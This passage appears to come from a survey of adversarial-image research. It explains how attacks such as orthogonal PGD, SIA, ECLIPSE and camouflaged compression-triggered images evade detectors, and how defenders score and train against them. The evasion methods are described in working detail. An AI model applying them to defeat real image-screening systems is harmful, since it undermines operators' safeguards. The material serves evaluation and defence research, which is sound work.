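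Combining detectors this way can also raise the false positive rate (FPR). If each detector has an FPR of 5%, the combination flags between 5% and 15% of clean images, depending on how much their false positives overlap.

They also attacked a defense that trains several MNIST classifiers on different subsets of the labels and treats disagreement among them as a sign of an attack. The attack made all the relevant classifiers agree on the wrong label for every image. It needed 81% more distortion than an attack on a single classifier, a larger increase than the three detectors produced on CIFAR-10.

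### Why one fixed weight can fail

The attacks above needed a suitable loss for each detector, and a poor choice can make a weak detector look strong. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) identify a general reason such attacks fail, which they call perturbation waste. The attack uses up its perturbation budget pushing the score of either the classifier or the detector much further than necessary, and never fools the other.

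A better weight could prevent this, but the attacker doesn't know it in advance, and the right value may change during the attack. Suppose an image has two pixels. The direction that moves the classifier fastest towards the wrong label is a = (3, 1), and the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest is b = (−1, 2). A weighted attack moves along a + λb. For a small step, progress towards each aim is proportional to the dot product of the step with that aim's direction:

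- Fooling: (a + λb) · a = 10 − λ
- Evasion: (a + λb) · b = 5λ − 1

Both aims improve if λ is between 0.2 and 10. Later in the attack, the detector's gradient might be 100 times smaller, so that b = (−0.01, 0.02). Both aims then improve only if λ is between 20 and 1,000, so no single weight works at both points. A weight of 1, for example, would work at the first point, but at the second it would make the image easier to detect with every step.

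One remedy is to pursue one aim at a time, which requires no weight between the two. In the selective version of their attack, Bryniarski and colleagues follow only the classifier's gradient until the image has the wrong label, then only the detector's gradient, and return to the classifier's if the label changes back. But if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step undoes much of the previous one.

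### Orthogonal steps

The orthogonal version removes the part of each step that would affect the other aim. To fool the classifier without changing the detector's score, the attack needs a step v = a − kb that is at right angles to b:

(a − kb) · b = 0, so k = (a · b) / (b · b)

v = a − [(a · b) / (b · b)] · b

With the original directions, a · b is −1 and b · b is 5, so k is −0.2 and v is (3, 1) + 0.2 · (−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4). The dot product of v and b is −2.8 + 2.8 = 0, so a small step along v leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. Progress towards the wrong label falls only from 10 to 9.8. Once the image has the wrong label, the attack swaps the roles of a and b and moves along (−0.7, 2.1), which lowers the detector's score without changing the label.

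Progress falls much more when the aims conflict strongly. If b were (−3, 0), the projected fooling step would be (0, 1), and progress would fall from 10 to 1. The calculation is also exact only for very small steps, and clipping the image to the perturbation budget can change the step's direction. Orthogonal PGD therefore reduces the conflict between the two aims but does not guarantee that any image meets both.

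### Results on four published detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both versions on four detectors from leading security and machine learning conferences:

- Honeypot plants deliberate weaknesses in the classifier that leave recognisable activations when an attack exploits them.
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a network to recognise attacks from the classifier's activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a second one that applies a wavelet transform first.
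- SPAM uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

They chose a random wrong label for each image and counted an attack as successful only if the image received that label and passed the detector. The table gives success rates at an FPR of 5% and a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 levels on the 0–255 scale. The first column of rates comes from the defenders' own evaluations:

| Detector | Data | Defenders' evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
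|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DLA | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% |
| SID | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| SPAM | ImageNet | 3% | not tested | 98.8% |

With a budget of about 8 levels, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. Bryniarski and colleagues claim in their abstract that the attack reduces accuracy to 0% with a 0% detection rate, but their measurements support this only at the larger budget. At the smaller budget, the orthogonal attack failed on most images against DLA, while the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often. An evaluator who ran only the orthogonal attack would therefore have overestimated DLA's robustness. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method without adapting it to the defence.

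The detectors could still catch some of the images. With the larger budget and an FPR of 50%, the orthogonal attack's success rate fell to 72% against DLA and 62% against SPAM, but few operators would accept rejecting half of all clean images. The SPAM result should also be read with some caution, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and trained a small neural network to replace its original final classifier. By contrast, the researchers who created Honeypot and DLA confirmed that the adversarial images evaded their own systems.

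### Imitating clean images at every layer

An attack designed to evade one detector may leave traces that another could find. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) therefore target the assumption, shared by many detectors, that adversarial images produce unusual intermediate features. Their statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) gives a set of adversarial images the same feature distribution as a set of clean images.

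They developed it against distributional detectors, which examine a batch of images and decide whether the whole batch is adversarial. These detectors typically use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar images are within each of two sets with how similar they are between the sets. It is near zero when the two sets have the same distribution. The attack solves

minimise over Δ: γ · Σᵢ MMDᵢ(clean set, X + Δ) + Σⱼ L(xⱼ + Δⱼ, target label of xⱼ)

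where X is the set of images, Δ contains one perturbation for each image, and MMDᵢ compares the features at layer i. The weight γ plays the part of λ.

In the main case study, Kaya and colleagues attacked 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 0.03 and 200 PGD steps. SAMMD, a recent distributional detector, recognised ordinary PGD images every time from samples of 30. When SIA matched features only at the layer before the logits, SAMMD's detection rate fell to 1% with samples of 100. But detectors at most of the earlier layers still recognised 80% to 100% of the samples.

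Similarly, matching the features at the fifth layer cut detection there to 3%, but a detector at the fourteenth layer still recognised every sample. When the attack matched all layers at once, 97% of the images fooled the classifier and no layer's detector recognised more than 3% of the samples. Moving the detector to another layer can therefore defeat an attack aimed at the original layer, but not an attack that covers the whole network.

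The attack also gives a measured example of the trade-off between the two aims. The detection rates below are for SAMMD with samples of 300:

| Weight γ | Images that fool the classifier | Samples detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

SAMMD's test is set to flag about 5% of clean samples, so at a weight of 32 the adversarial samples are already flagged almost as rarely as clean ones. Raising the weight to 128 adds little useful evasion and lowers attack success by 39 points. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, though Kaya and colleagues avoided it by searching for a good weight.

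Distributional detectors are less practical than single-image detectors because they rely on each batch being either entirely adversarial or entirely clean. However, Kaya and colleagues report that SIA, without any adjustment, also reduced several published single-image detectors to near-chance performance. Some of these detectors had passed their designers' own adaptive tests.

### Training detectors on adaptive attacks

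Defenders have responded by training detectors on images designed to evade them. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, keep the classifier f fixed and train the detector g by solving

minimise over φ: E[ max over δ: L(f(x + δ), y) + B(g(x + δ), adversarial) ]

where φ stands for the detector's parameters, and L and B are the losses of the classifier and the detector. The inner problem finds an image that fools both networks, and the outer one changes the detector so that it recognises that image. Including the classifier's loss matters because an image that evades the detector but keeps its correct label does no harm. Since the two gradients can conflict, Lapid and colleagues use the selective and orthogonal methods to find the training images.

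They tested six detector architectures on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They report much better detection of adaptive attacks with no loss of clean accuracy. The classifier's accuracy cannot change because training does not modify it, so any worse performance on clean images would appear in the detector's FPR.

Training also covers only the evasive images that the attack finds. The noise-based detector of Hosseini and colleagues, for example, remained easy to evade after repeated retraining. Evaluating a detector trained this way therefore requires a new attack after training, preferably one that searches differently from the one used in training.

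*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adds a second classifier, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the first. During training, a seven-step PGD attack looks for images that fool the classifier, mislead the verifier and have late-layer features resembling those of the wrong class. The verifier learns to give these images their original labels. After training, the detection score is one minus the probability the verifier gives to the classifier's label. If the classifier returns "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 10%, the score is 0.9.

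The detector was tested on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, and each evaluation used 1,000 images that had fooled the classifier. The PGD attack optimised against both networks for 80 steps, with an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. A second attack, in the style of Carlini and Wagner, ran for 160 steps with an L2 limit of 3.0. The detector flagged between 5.1% and 5.6% of clean images.

| Data | AUROC, PGD | Evasion rate, PGD | Evasion rate, L2 attack |
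|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 80.8% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 79.9% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

Four simpler detectors had evasion rates of 97% to 100% under attacks aimed directly at them, so the verifier was a clear improvement. Nearly all of the improvement came from training on adaptive attacks. Removing that training raised the evasion rate on CIFAR-10 from 53.8% to 99.8%. The term that makes training images resemble the wrong class improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but slightly weakened detection. The evasion rate under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 51.1% without that term.

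The L2 results partly reflect a larger budget. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allows much larger changes. For a 96 × 96 image, the original size of STL-10 photographs, the same change gives a distance of 5.2. At that size, the L2 limit is the stricter one, which may explain why the L2 attack did worse on STL-10.

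It is less clear whether the L∞ attacks were strong enough. Two other attacks gave evasion rates within about one point of those in the table: a variant of PGD with automatic step sizes, and AutoAttack followed by PGD against the detector. This is encouraging, but all three attacks optimise against the same score, and the last one finishes with PGD, so they could share a weakness. The paper does not give the weights used in these tests, which did not include selective or orthogonal PGD.

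The attacks also fooled the classifier at least 96% of the time but evaded the detector only a little more than half the time. This could be because the attacks put too much weight on fooling the classifier, or because the detector is strong. The reported evasion rates are therefore best read as lower bounds on what a better attack could achieve.

### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector that reads intermediate features usually stops working when the operator replaces the classifier, because the new network computes different features. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reuses most of the old detector. It converts the features at four layers into vectors of 128 numbers and trains a network on the relationships between these vectors. For a new classifier, it keeps that network fixed and trains only the parts that translate the new features into the form the network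 takes as input.

They evaluated it on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, with images of 32 × 32 pixels and an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Each attack targeted the classifier and the detector with equal weights of 1. The table compares the transferred detector with one trained from scratch on the new classifier, averaged over datasets, classifiers and amounts of training data:

| Attack | Steps | AUROC, trained from scratch | AUROC, transferred |
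|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| PGD | 20 | 81.0% | 87.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner style | 40 | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 100 | 87.7% | 91.2% |

The overall averages were 84.0% and 87.7%. The transferred detector did worse when only 1% of the training data was available for the new classifier, at 76.4% compared with 78.9%. Without adaptation, the old detector had an AUROC of 29.9%, well below chance.

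The paper reports only accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5, not TPR at a chosen FPR. At that threshold, the transferred detector correctly classified 70.8% of images as clean or adversarial, compared with 66.5% for the detector trained from scratch.

The 100-step attack was the easiest to detect and the single-step attack the hardest, even though more steps should help an attacker. This may be partly because weaker attacks leave more images with their correct labels and with less disturbed features. The attack's objective may also contribute. Except in the Carlini-Wagner version, its classifier term is the cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a more confident mistake after the label has changed. With a fixed weight of 1, a longer attack may use its extra steps to raise confidence more than the attacker needs, making the image easier to detect.

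The attacks worked against the classifier, which labeled only about 9% of the attacked images correctly. That accuracy doesn't measure how well they worked against the detector, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far list stronger adaptive attacks as future work. Selective PGD would be a natural first choice, since it stops optimizing against the classifier as soon as the label is wrong.

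## What experiments show when survival and evasion are both measured

Most experiments on adversarial images measure either survival or detection, and their results can't be combined to show whether the images that survive a transformation also evade a detector. Two recent studies each introduced an attack and measured both properties. One attack is called ECLIPSE, and the other uses camouflaged images that fool a classifier only after compression or resizing. Both studies report survival and evasion as separate averages, but neither reports the share of images that passed both tests.

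### Why the detector matters

In the earlier two-pixel example, a blur cancelled the ordinary perturbation (1, −1) but not (1, 1). Suppose the operator adds a detector that checks whether the sum of the two pixels is unusual. This detector notices (1, 1) and misses (1, −1). If it checks the difference between the pixels instead, it notices (1, −1) and misses (1, 1):

| Perturbation | Survives the blur | Change in the sum | Change in the difference |
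|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | No | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 2 | 0 |

Surviving images are therefore easier to detect with the first detector and harder to detect with the second.

Changing the label after the blur requires raising the two pixels by an average of at least 0.8, which raises their sum by at least 1.6. If clean images vary little enough for the operator to flag any change in the sum above 1.5, the sum detector catches every image that survives the blur, however good the attack. The difference detector catches none of the surviving images that change both pixels equally. So whether an image can both survive and evade detection can depend on the detector, even when the classifier and transformation are the same.

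### The ECLIPSE attack

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, designed ECLIPSE for an attacker who can send images to a classifier and see its confidence scores but cannot compute its gradients. The attack estimates the gradients from queries and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random sample of pixel values. As the attack goes on, take them increasingly from the parts of the picture that matter most to a similar classifier on the attacker's own computer.
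2. Change each sampled value in turn, query the target classifier, and record how its confidence in the wrong label changes.
3. Blur these measurements with a 3 × 3 filter, so that each one also affects the neighbouring pixels.
4. Add the scaled result to the image, within the perturbation budget, and keep the new image if confidence in the wrong label has risen.

The attack stops once that confidence exceeds 50%. ECLIPSE blurs the estimated gradient rather than the photograph, so the photograph stays sharp while the perturbation loses fine detail. Losing that detail should help the perturbation survive JPEG compression.

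Panebianco and colleagues tested ECLIPSE on animal photographs from the Animals-10 dataset, trying to make a classifier label cats as dogs. They compared it with three other query-based attacks. SimBA changes individual pixel values by a fixed amount, SimBA-DCT does the same to individual frequencies, and the Square Attack adds large squares to the image. The L∞ budget was 0.1 on a 0–1 pixel scale, or about 25 on the 0–255 scale, roughly three times the budget of 8 in many of the experiments described earlier.

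The table combines their compression and detection results. The compression columns show how much confidence in the "dog" label the images lost under JPEG:

| Attack | Median loss | Lost less than 0.3 | Lost less than 0.05 | Detector's AUROC | Detector's TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 0.15 | 89.3% | 18.7% | 50% | 1% |
| Square Attack | 0.50 | 26.7% | 15.3% | 96% | 91% |
| SimBA | 0.50 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 63% | 26% |
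| SimBA-DCT | 0.50 | 4.7% | 1.3% | 73% | 47% |

In their conclusion, Panebianco and colleagues say that ECLIPSE achieves adversarial success after compression in 89% of cases. That figure is the share of images that lost less than 0.3 in confidence. Since the attack stops when confidence in "dog" is just above 50%, an image could lose 0.29, end up at about 21% and still count as a success. Even the median loss of 0.15 would leave it at about 35%, where "cat" could easily be the top label again.

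They count only the 18.7% that lost less than 0.05 as having "survived". This is probably closer to the survival rate as defined earlier, though some images with larger losses may also have kept the "dog" label. ECLIPSE's lead over the Square Attack is small by this measure. All the percentages are consistent with 150 images per attack, the number used in the detection test, which would mean that 28 images survived for ECLIPSE and 23 for the Square Attack.

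### What the ECLIPSE detector measures

For each attack, Panebianco and colleagues trained a separate detector to distinguish the adversarial images from the originals. Each detector is a support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups, and it uses the frequency spectrum of the whole image, computed with the discrete cosine transform. It does not use the target classifier's intermediate features, so ECLIPSE's AUROC of 50% does not show whether a detector that compares layers or measures distances between features would catch the attack. Those features must change somewhere, because the attack still has to turn the classifier's prediction from "cat" to "dog".

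The result is also limited evidence about frequencies. A chance-level score from 150 adversarial images may mean that the detector was too weak to find the trace, as happened with one of Metzen's detectors. The reported accuracy doesn't help, because it was 87% for ECLIPSE even though the detector found only 1% of the attacks, which is possible only if most of the test images were clean.

The comparison does not support a general trade-off between survival and evasion. ECLIPSE and the Square Attack had the highest survival, but one was the hardest to detect and the other the easiest. SimBA-DCT had the lowest survival, although it mainly changes low frequencies, which JPEG tends to preserve. A perturbation's frequency range alone therefore does not predict whether it will survive, perhaps because a small change can undo the misclassification when an image has only just crossed into the wrong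 label.

The detector flagged only about 1% of the ECLIPSE images, so nearly all of those that survived must also have escaped detection. For the Square Attack, 15.3% of the images survived and the detector flagged 91%, so the share that both survived and escaped detection could be anywhere from zero to 9%. These estimates apply to a site that screens the original upload, because the study describes no test of the detector on compressed images.

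### Effects of individual parts of ECLIPSE

Different attacks vary in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why one survives or evades better than another. Panebianco and colleagues also removed one part of ECLIPSE at a time:

| Version | Lost less than 0.05 | Detector's AUROC | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 50% | 8,125 |
| Without the blur | 0.7% | 68% | 12,870 |
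| Without the local classifier | 16.0% | 71% | 9,880 |

Blurring the gradient helped more images survive and made them harder for this detector to catch. Using the local classifier also made the images harder to detect but hardly changed how many survived. The differences in detection AUROC are less certain than the blur's effect on survival, because AUROC varied considerably between rounds of cross-validation, with a reported spread of 9 points without the blur and 14 points without the local classifier.

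An operator could also look for signs of the attack in the queries. ECLIPSE typically needs thousands of queries for one image, and Panebianco and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might have to spread them over several accounts. A detector that examines only the finished image would miss this evidence.

The images might also look suspicious to people. In a survey of 127 participants, 63% of the ratings for ECLIPSE images were "not altered" or "slightly visible", compared with 82% for SimBA-DCT. The survey used a budget of 0.05, half the budget in the compression and detection tests, so the images that survived compression may have been more visible than the ones people rated.

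### Images that become adversarial after compression

ECLIPSE images fool the classifier before compression, and some still fool it afterwards. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, developed images that the classifier labels correctly at first but mislabels after scaling or JPEG compression. The survival rate excludes these images.

The two-pixel classifier shows how this is possible. The change (0.6, 1) raises the score by 3 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, short of the 2 needed to change the label. The blur turns it into (0.8, 0.8), which raises the score by exactly 2.

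A camouflaged image combines two perturbations: a mostly low-frequency attack that pushes the classifier towards a wrong label, and a mostly high-frequency camouflage that counteracts that push. Scaling and compression remove much of the camouflage but leave the attack in place.

Zou and colleagues make the perturbations in two stages. They first train a generator, a network that outputs an attack perturbation for any image, to fool a source model after random amounts of scaling and compression. They then optimise the camouflage for each image over 100 steps, with three aims for the source model's features at one intermediate layer:

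- Before preprocessing, the features should be close to those of the clean image.
- Before preprocessing, they should also be far from those of the attack without camouflage.
- After preprocessing, they should be close to those of the preprocessed attack without camouflage.

The attack is designed to make an image's features resemble those of a clean image during detection and to restore the adversarial features afterwards. The attacker does not need access to the target model, because the images are meant to transfer from the source model to other models.

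### The conditions behind the 96.3% result

Zou and colleagues report that the average fooling rate on robust models "could reach 96.3%" after preprocessing, 13.5 percentage points above the best rival attack. They used one ImageNet photograph from each class and counted any wrong label as a success. By default, images were 448 × 448 pixels, JPEG quality was 50, and the L∞ budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale. They also tested a version with stronger camouflage that can exceed this budget.

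Only four of the eight networks in the group of robust models had been trained on adversarial images. The other four included standard networks such as Inception-v3, so the 96.3% success rate doesn't describe adversarially trained classifiers alone. The phrase "could reach" also suggests that the figure comes from the most favourable setting rather than a typical one.

How well the camouflage worked depended on which model classified the image. Before preprocessing, the source model correctly labeled over 97% of the images. Three adversarially trained models averaged about 84%, but nine ordinary models averaged only about 63%, so on average the ordinary models misclassified more than a third of the images before compression could trigger them.

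In a separate test, 89.2% of the images evaded an adversarial-image detector, about four times the rate of the rival attacks. This detector matches distributions of the classifier's predictions, so the test gives little direct evidence about detectors that use intermediate features, even though the attack optimises those features at one layer. Since the 96.3% and 89.2% come from different tests, multiplying them would not give a reliable joint success rate.

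Zou and colleagues also found a trade-off between camouflage and attack success. Without the second stage, 92.8% of the images fooled the classifiers after preprocessing, but only 7.2% were classified correctly before it. Ten steps of camouflage raised the share classified correctly before preprocessing to 37.2%, while the share that fooled the classifiers afterward fell only to 91.6%. Further steps improved camouflage but lowered attack success.

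Too much camouflage can also survive compression and suppress the attack. In a test on image-recognition services from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, the version with stronger camouflage fooled them less often than the standard version. Zou and colleagues suggest that the services' preprocessing did not fully remove the extra camouflage.

### Detection before and after the trigger

The 89.2% evasion rate applies to a detector that receives the image before scaling and compression, as on the photo-sharing site described earlier. In the messaging app, the detector receives an image that has already lost much of its camouflage.

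Evasion could be much lower in the messaging app. Zou and colleagues note that preprocessing the image before sending it produces an ordinary adversarial example. In their detector test, the rival attacks, which also produce ordinary adversarial examples, evaded detection about a quarter as often as the camouflaged images did. Compression and scaling may weaken the signs the detector relies on, so the rivals' rate is only a rough guide to evasion in the app.

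The photo site could scale and compress a copy of each upload, screen that copy as well, and compare the classifier's predictions for the two images. In an example with two labels, if the probability of the wrong label rises from 10% for the original to 90% for the copy, the L1 distance between the predictions is 1.6. This is above the threshold of 1.21 that Xu and colleagues used for feature squeezing on ImageNet.

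A camouflaged image succeeds only if the real preprocessing changes its predicted label, so its predictions before and after preprocessing must differ. Images optimised with EOT have the advantage of stable predictions. An attacker's best choice can therefore depend on both where the detector sits and what it measures. To detect camouflage by comparing predictions, the operator would still need a transformation close enough to the real one to trigger it.

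### Attack strength in poisoned training data

Some researchers expect stronger attacks to be easier to detect in general. In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in data poisoning attacks on LASSO, a linear regression method that drops less useful features by setting their weights to zero. In data poisoning, an attacker adds malicious examples to a model's training data.

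In a constructed dataset, adding one malicious point to 50 ordinary ones lowered the model's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. But the most damaging points tended to lie far from the clean data, where simple outlier detectors could find them. Frederickson and colleagues therefore changed the attacker's objective to

maximise over x: W(x) − φ · Λ(x)

where W is the damage from adding point x, Λ is how easily an outlier detector can find it, and φ is the weight on evasion. In their main version, the attacker keeps each malicious point within a chosen distance of the nearest clean one. When the defender removed points beyond a distance threshold, the attack reduced accuracy only to about 94%, because a point close enough to pass could do less damage.

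They then varied the attacker's distance limit on three tables of real data, covering spam emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. As the limit rose, the points generally did more damage and received higher outlier scores from four kinds of detector.

This is a trade-off between damage and detection, and the experiments did not include images or transformations. It could apply to surviving images when survival requires a larger perturbation. In the two-pixel example, surviving the blur takes a 40% larger budget. A detector that measures overall distance from clean images would give the larger perturbation a higher suspicion score, but one that checks only the difference between the pixels could miss it. Frederickson and colleagues see no reason to doubt that the pattern holds for other learners that resist small changes in their data, but this is a conjecture.

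### Predicting detection from the perturbation

In *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023) tested how well a perturbation's size and shape predict whether a detector flags it. If these properties determined detection, researchers could use them to estimate how optimising for survival would affect evasion. The team ran 10 attacks with 222 configurations on CIFAR-10 photographs and kept the 18,062 adversarial images that fooled the classifier.

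One study compared each adversarial image with its original using four norms and eight measures of image quality. It then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether each of two detectors would flag the image. The detectors were feature squeezing and MagNet, which measures how far an image is from its reconstruction by a network trained on clean images.

| Measurements used | Accuracy for MagNet | Accuracy for feature squeezing |
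|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| L2 only | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| All four norms | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| All eight image-quality measures | 93.6% | 94.9% |

These are accuracies for predicting the detector's decision, not for detecting attacks. The results show that a single norm leaves out useful information. In one example, two adversarial images had L2 distances of 10.72 and 10.73 and similar values for the other norms, yet both detectors flagged one image and missed the other.

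The predictor's high accuracy may not extend to new images. All the adversarial images came from the first 100 test photographs, so a random split would put different versions of the same photograph in both the training and test data. The predictor could then learn features of individual photographs as well as of perturbations.

Puccetti and colleagues also tested the predictor on attacks that were not in its training data. Its predictions were all correct for an iterative version of FGSM. On the Carlini-Wagner attack, however, its accuracy was only 40% for MagNet and 32% for feature squeezing, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. A predictor trained on ordinary attacks might therefore be badly wrong about images optimised to survive compression.

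In a 2024 follow-up, *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, the same researchers, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, expanded the experiment to 12 attacks and two classifiers. They looked for groups of attacks with similar perturbations, success rates and detection rates, which would let an evaluator test one attack from each group. Only Boundary and HopSkipJump, which both search using the classifier's labels alone, matched consistently. FGSM and its iterative version were a weaker match.

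High attack success did not predict detection either. PGD, NewtonFool and the Elastic Net attack all had 100% success rates. MagNet caught 99% of the PGD images but only 8% of NewtonFool's and 10% of Elastic Net's, with a false positive rate of about 2%. PGD's high detection rate may come partly from its settings, since its largest budget was 1,000 times FGSM's.

Puccetti and colleagues conclude that removing attacks from a test set can make an evaluation less reliable. Their experiments did not measure survival, but the same caution applies to experiments that do. Results for ECLIPSE's blurred gradients do not show how well the same detector would catch an EOT image or a camouflaged one.

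### Transfer to unfamiliar detectors

An attacker who doesn't know which detector the operator uses may make images that evade several available detectors and hope they also evade the real one. *RAID* provides evidence about this strategy for a different kind of detector, which decides whether a picture is AI-generated. Because this detector is itself the classifier under attack, survival and evasion become one requirement, which is that the altered picture must still fool the detector after a website has processed it.

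In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) optimised images against seven detectors at once and released 216,000 of them. With an L∞ budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, the images reduced the AUROC of one detector outside those seven from 93% to 34%, and of another from 78% to 15%. Three other independently developed detectors lost between 20% and 25% of their original AUROC. Optimising against several detectors helped because attacks on a single one often transferred poorly to detectors with a different architecture.

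The adversarial images made by Eddoubi and colleagues may not keep their effect on a real website. The researchers saved them in PNG, a lossless format, to avoid losses from JPEG compression. Converting the images to PNG hardly changed the results, but this tests the effect of rounding pixel values, not of JPEG compression. The researchers state that they did not design the perturbations to withstand post-processing, and they leave that to future work.

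An attacker could add EOT to make the images survive compression, but it isn't clear whether they would transfer better or worse to unfamiliar detectors. The perturbation would have to work under more conditions within the same budget, which might leave less room for features that fool many detectors. But several attacks that Zou and colleagues review use random resizing or shifting during optimisation to improve transfer between ordinary classifiers. A direct test would optimise two sets of images with the same budget, one with random compression and one without, and compare them on the same unfamiliar detectors before and after JPEG.

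## How the two results are combined into one score

An operator wants to know how many attacked images get through the whole system with a wrong label. The most direct score counts the images that both survive the transformations and evade detection. Separate averages for survival and evasion don't give this number, because the images that survive may not be the ones that evade detection. A formula can combine the two averages instead, but which attack looks stronger can depend on the formula.

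### Counting the images that pass both tests

The joint success rate is the share of eligible images that fool the classifier and evade the detector. System robust accuracy is one minus this rate, so it is the share that the classifier labels correctly or the detector flags.

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images that the classifier labels correctly when clean. After compression, 450 of the altered images have a wrong label, and 90 of those 450 pass the detector. All of these figures are then correct:

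| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share that fool the classifier after compression | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
| Conditional evasion (among images that fool the classifier) | 90 / 450 | 20% |
| Joint success rate | 90 / 1,000 | 9% |
| System robust accuracy | 910 / 1,000 | 91% |

Suppose 450 of 1,000 adversarial images still fool the classifier after transformation, and 90 of those 450 escape the detector. The evasion rate among the 450 is 20%, and the joint success rate over all 1,000 is 9%. If the detector also passes 300 of the 550 images that the classifier labels correctly, the evasion rate over all 1,000 images is 39%, although 300 of the 390 images that escape detection do no harm.

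The survival rate has yet another denominator, the number of images that had a wrong label before compression. Suppose there were 500 of these, including all 450 that have a wrong label afterwards. The survival rate is then 90%, and multiplying it by the conditional evasion of 20% gives 18% of the 500 images. The share of all 1,000 images is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09, which is exact because each rate counts only the images that passed the previous stage. This calculation would miss camouflaged images.

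Yun and colleagues use two denominators in the same paper. They count only images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack in their adaptive tests, but every attacked image in their threshold analysis. Suppose the 1,000 images above came from a test set of 1,100. The classifier mislabels the other 100 even when they are clean, and 80 of those pass the detector after the attack. Over the whole test set, 170 images get through with a wrong label, so system robust accuracy is 84.5% instead of 91% for the same system and attack.

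### Including mistakes on clean images

A detector that flags every image gives a system robust accuracy of 100% and is useless. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines a stricter measure, the robust risk with detection:

R = E[ max over x̂: 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, reject} } ], with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

Here f is the combined classifier and detector, which returns either a label or "reject". 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, d is the distance between two images, and E is the average over clean images. An image therefore counts as a failure if the system mislabels or rejects its clean version, or if any permitted change makes the system return a wrong label rather than rejecting the image.

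Suppose the detector in the example also flags 50 of the 1,000 correctly labeled clean images, and none of these is among the 90 successful attacks. The failures are then 100 + 50 + 90 = 240 of 1,100 images, or 21.8%. The true risk may be higher, because the definition covers every permitted change and a real attack tries only some of them. The definition does not include a transformation, but an evaluator could add one by applying it to both x and x̂ before they reach the system.

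Tramèr encourages researchers to report this risk directly. For papers that don't, he uses an upper bound:

R ≤ FPR + FNR + clean error

The false negative rate (FNR) is the same as the evasion rate. One CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, an FPR of at most 20% and an FNR of at most 19%. These add up to a risk of at most 44%, so the robust accuracy is at least 56%. The accuracy implied by these figures could be higher, because the sum counts an image twice if it causes two kinds of error. But the calculation assumes that the published attack is the worst possible one, so a stronger attack could push the real accuracy below 56%. An AUROC alone gives no useful bound of this kind.

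### Formulas that combine two averages

Sometimes a study gives only a survival rate, s, and an evasion rate, e. Their harmonic mean is 2se / (s + e), which is lower than the ordinary mean when the two rates differ.

| Score | Attack A | Attack B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Evasion | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.60 | A |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.36 | Tie |
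| Harmonic mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| Possible joint success rate | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | Unknown |

To find the possible joint rates for A, take 100 images, of which 90 survive and 40 evade. At most, all 40 evading images also survive, which gives 0.40. At the other extreme, as many evading images as possible are among the 10 that do not survive. The other 30 must then be survivors, which gives 0.30. In general, the joint rate J satisfies

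max(0, s + e − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(s, e)

For B, the lower limit is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and the upper limit is 0.6. The same two averages could come from any of these sets of 100 images:

| How the results overlap in B | Survive and evade | Survive only | Evade only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Independently | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| As little as possible | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

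B's joint success rate could therefore be anywhere from half to twice A's. Any formula that uses only the two averages would give B the same score wherever in that range it falls.

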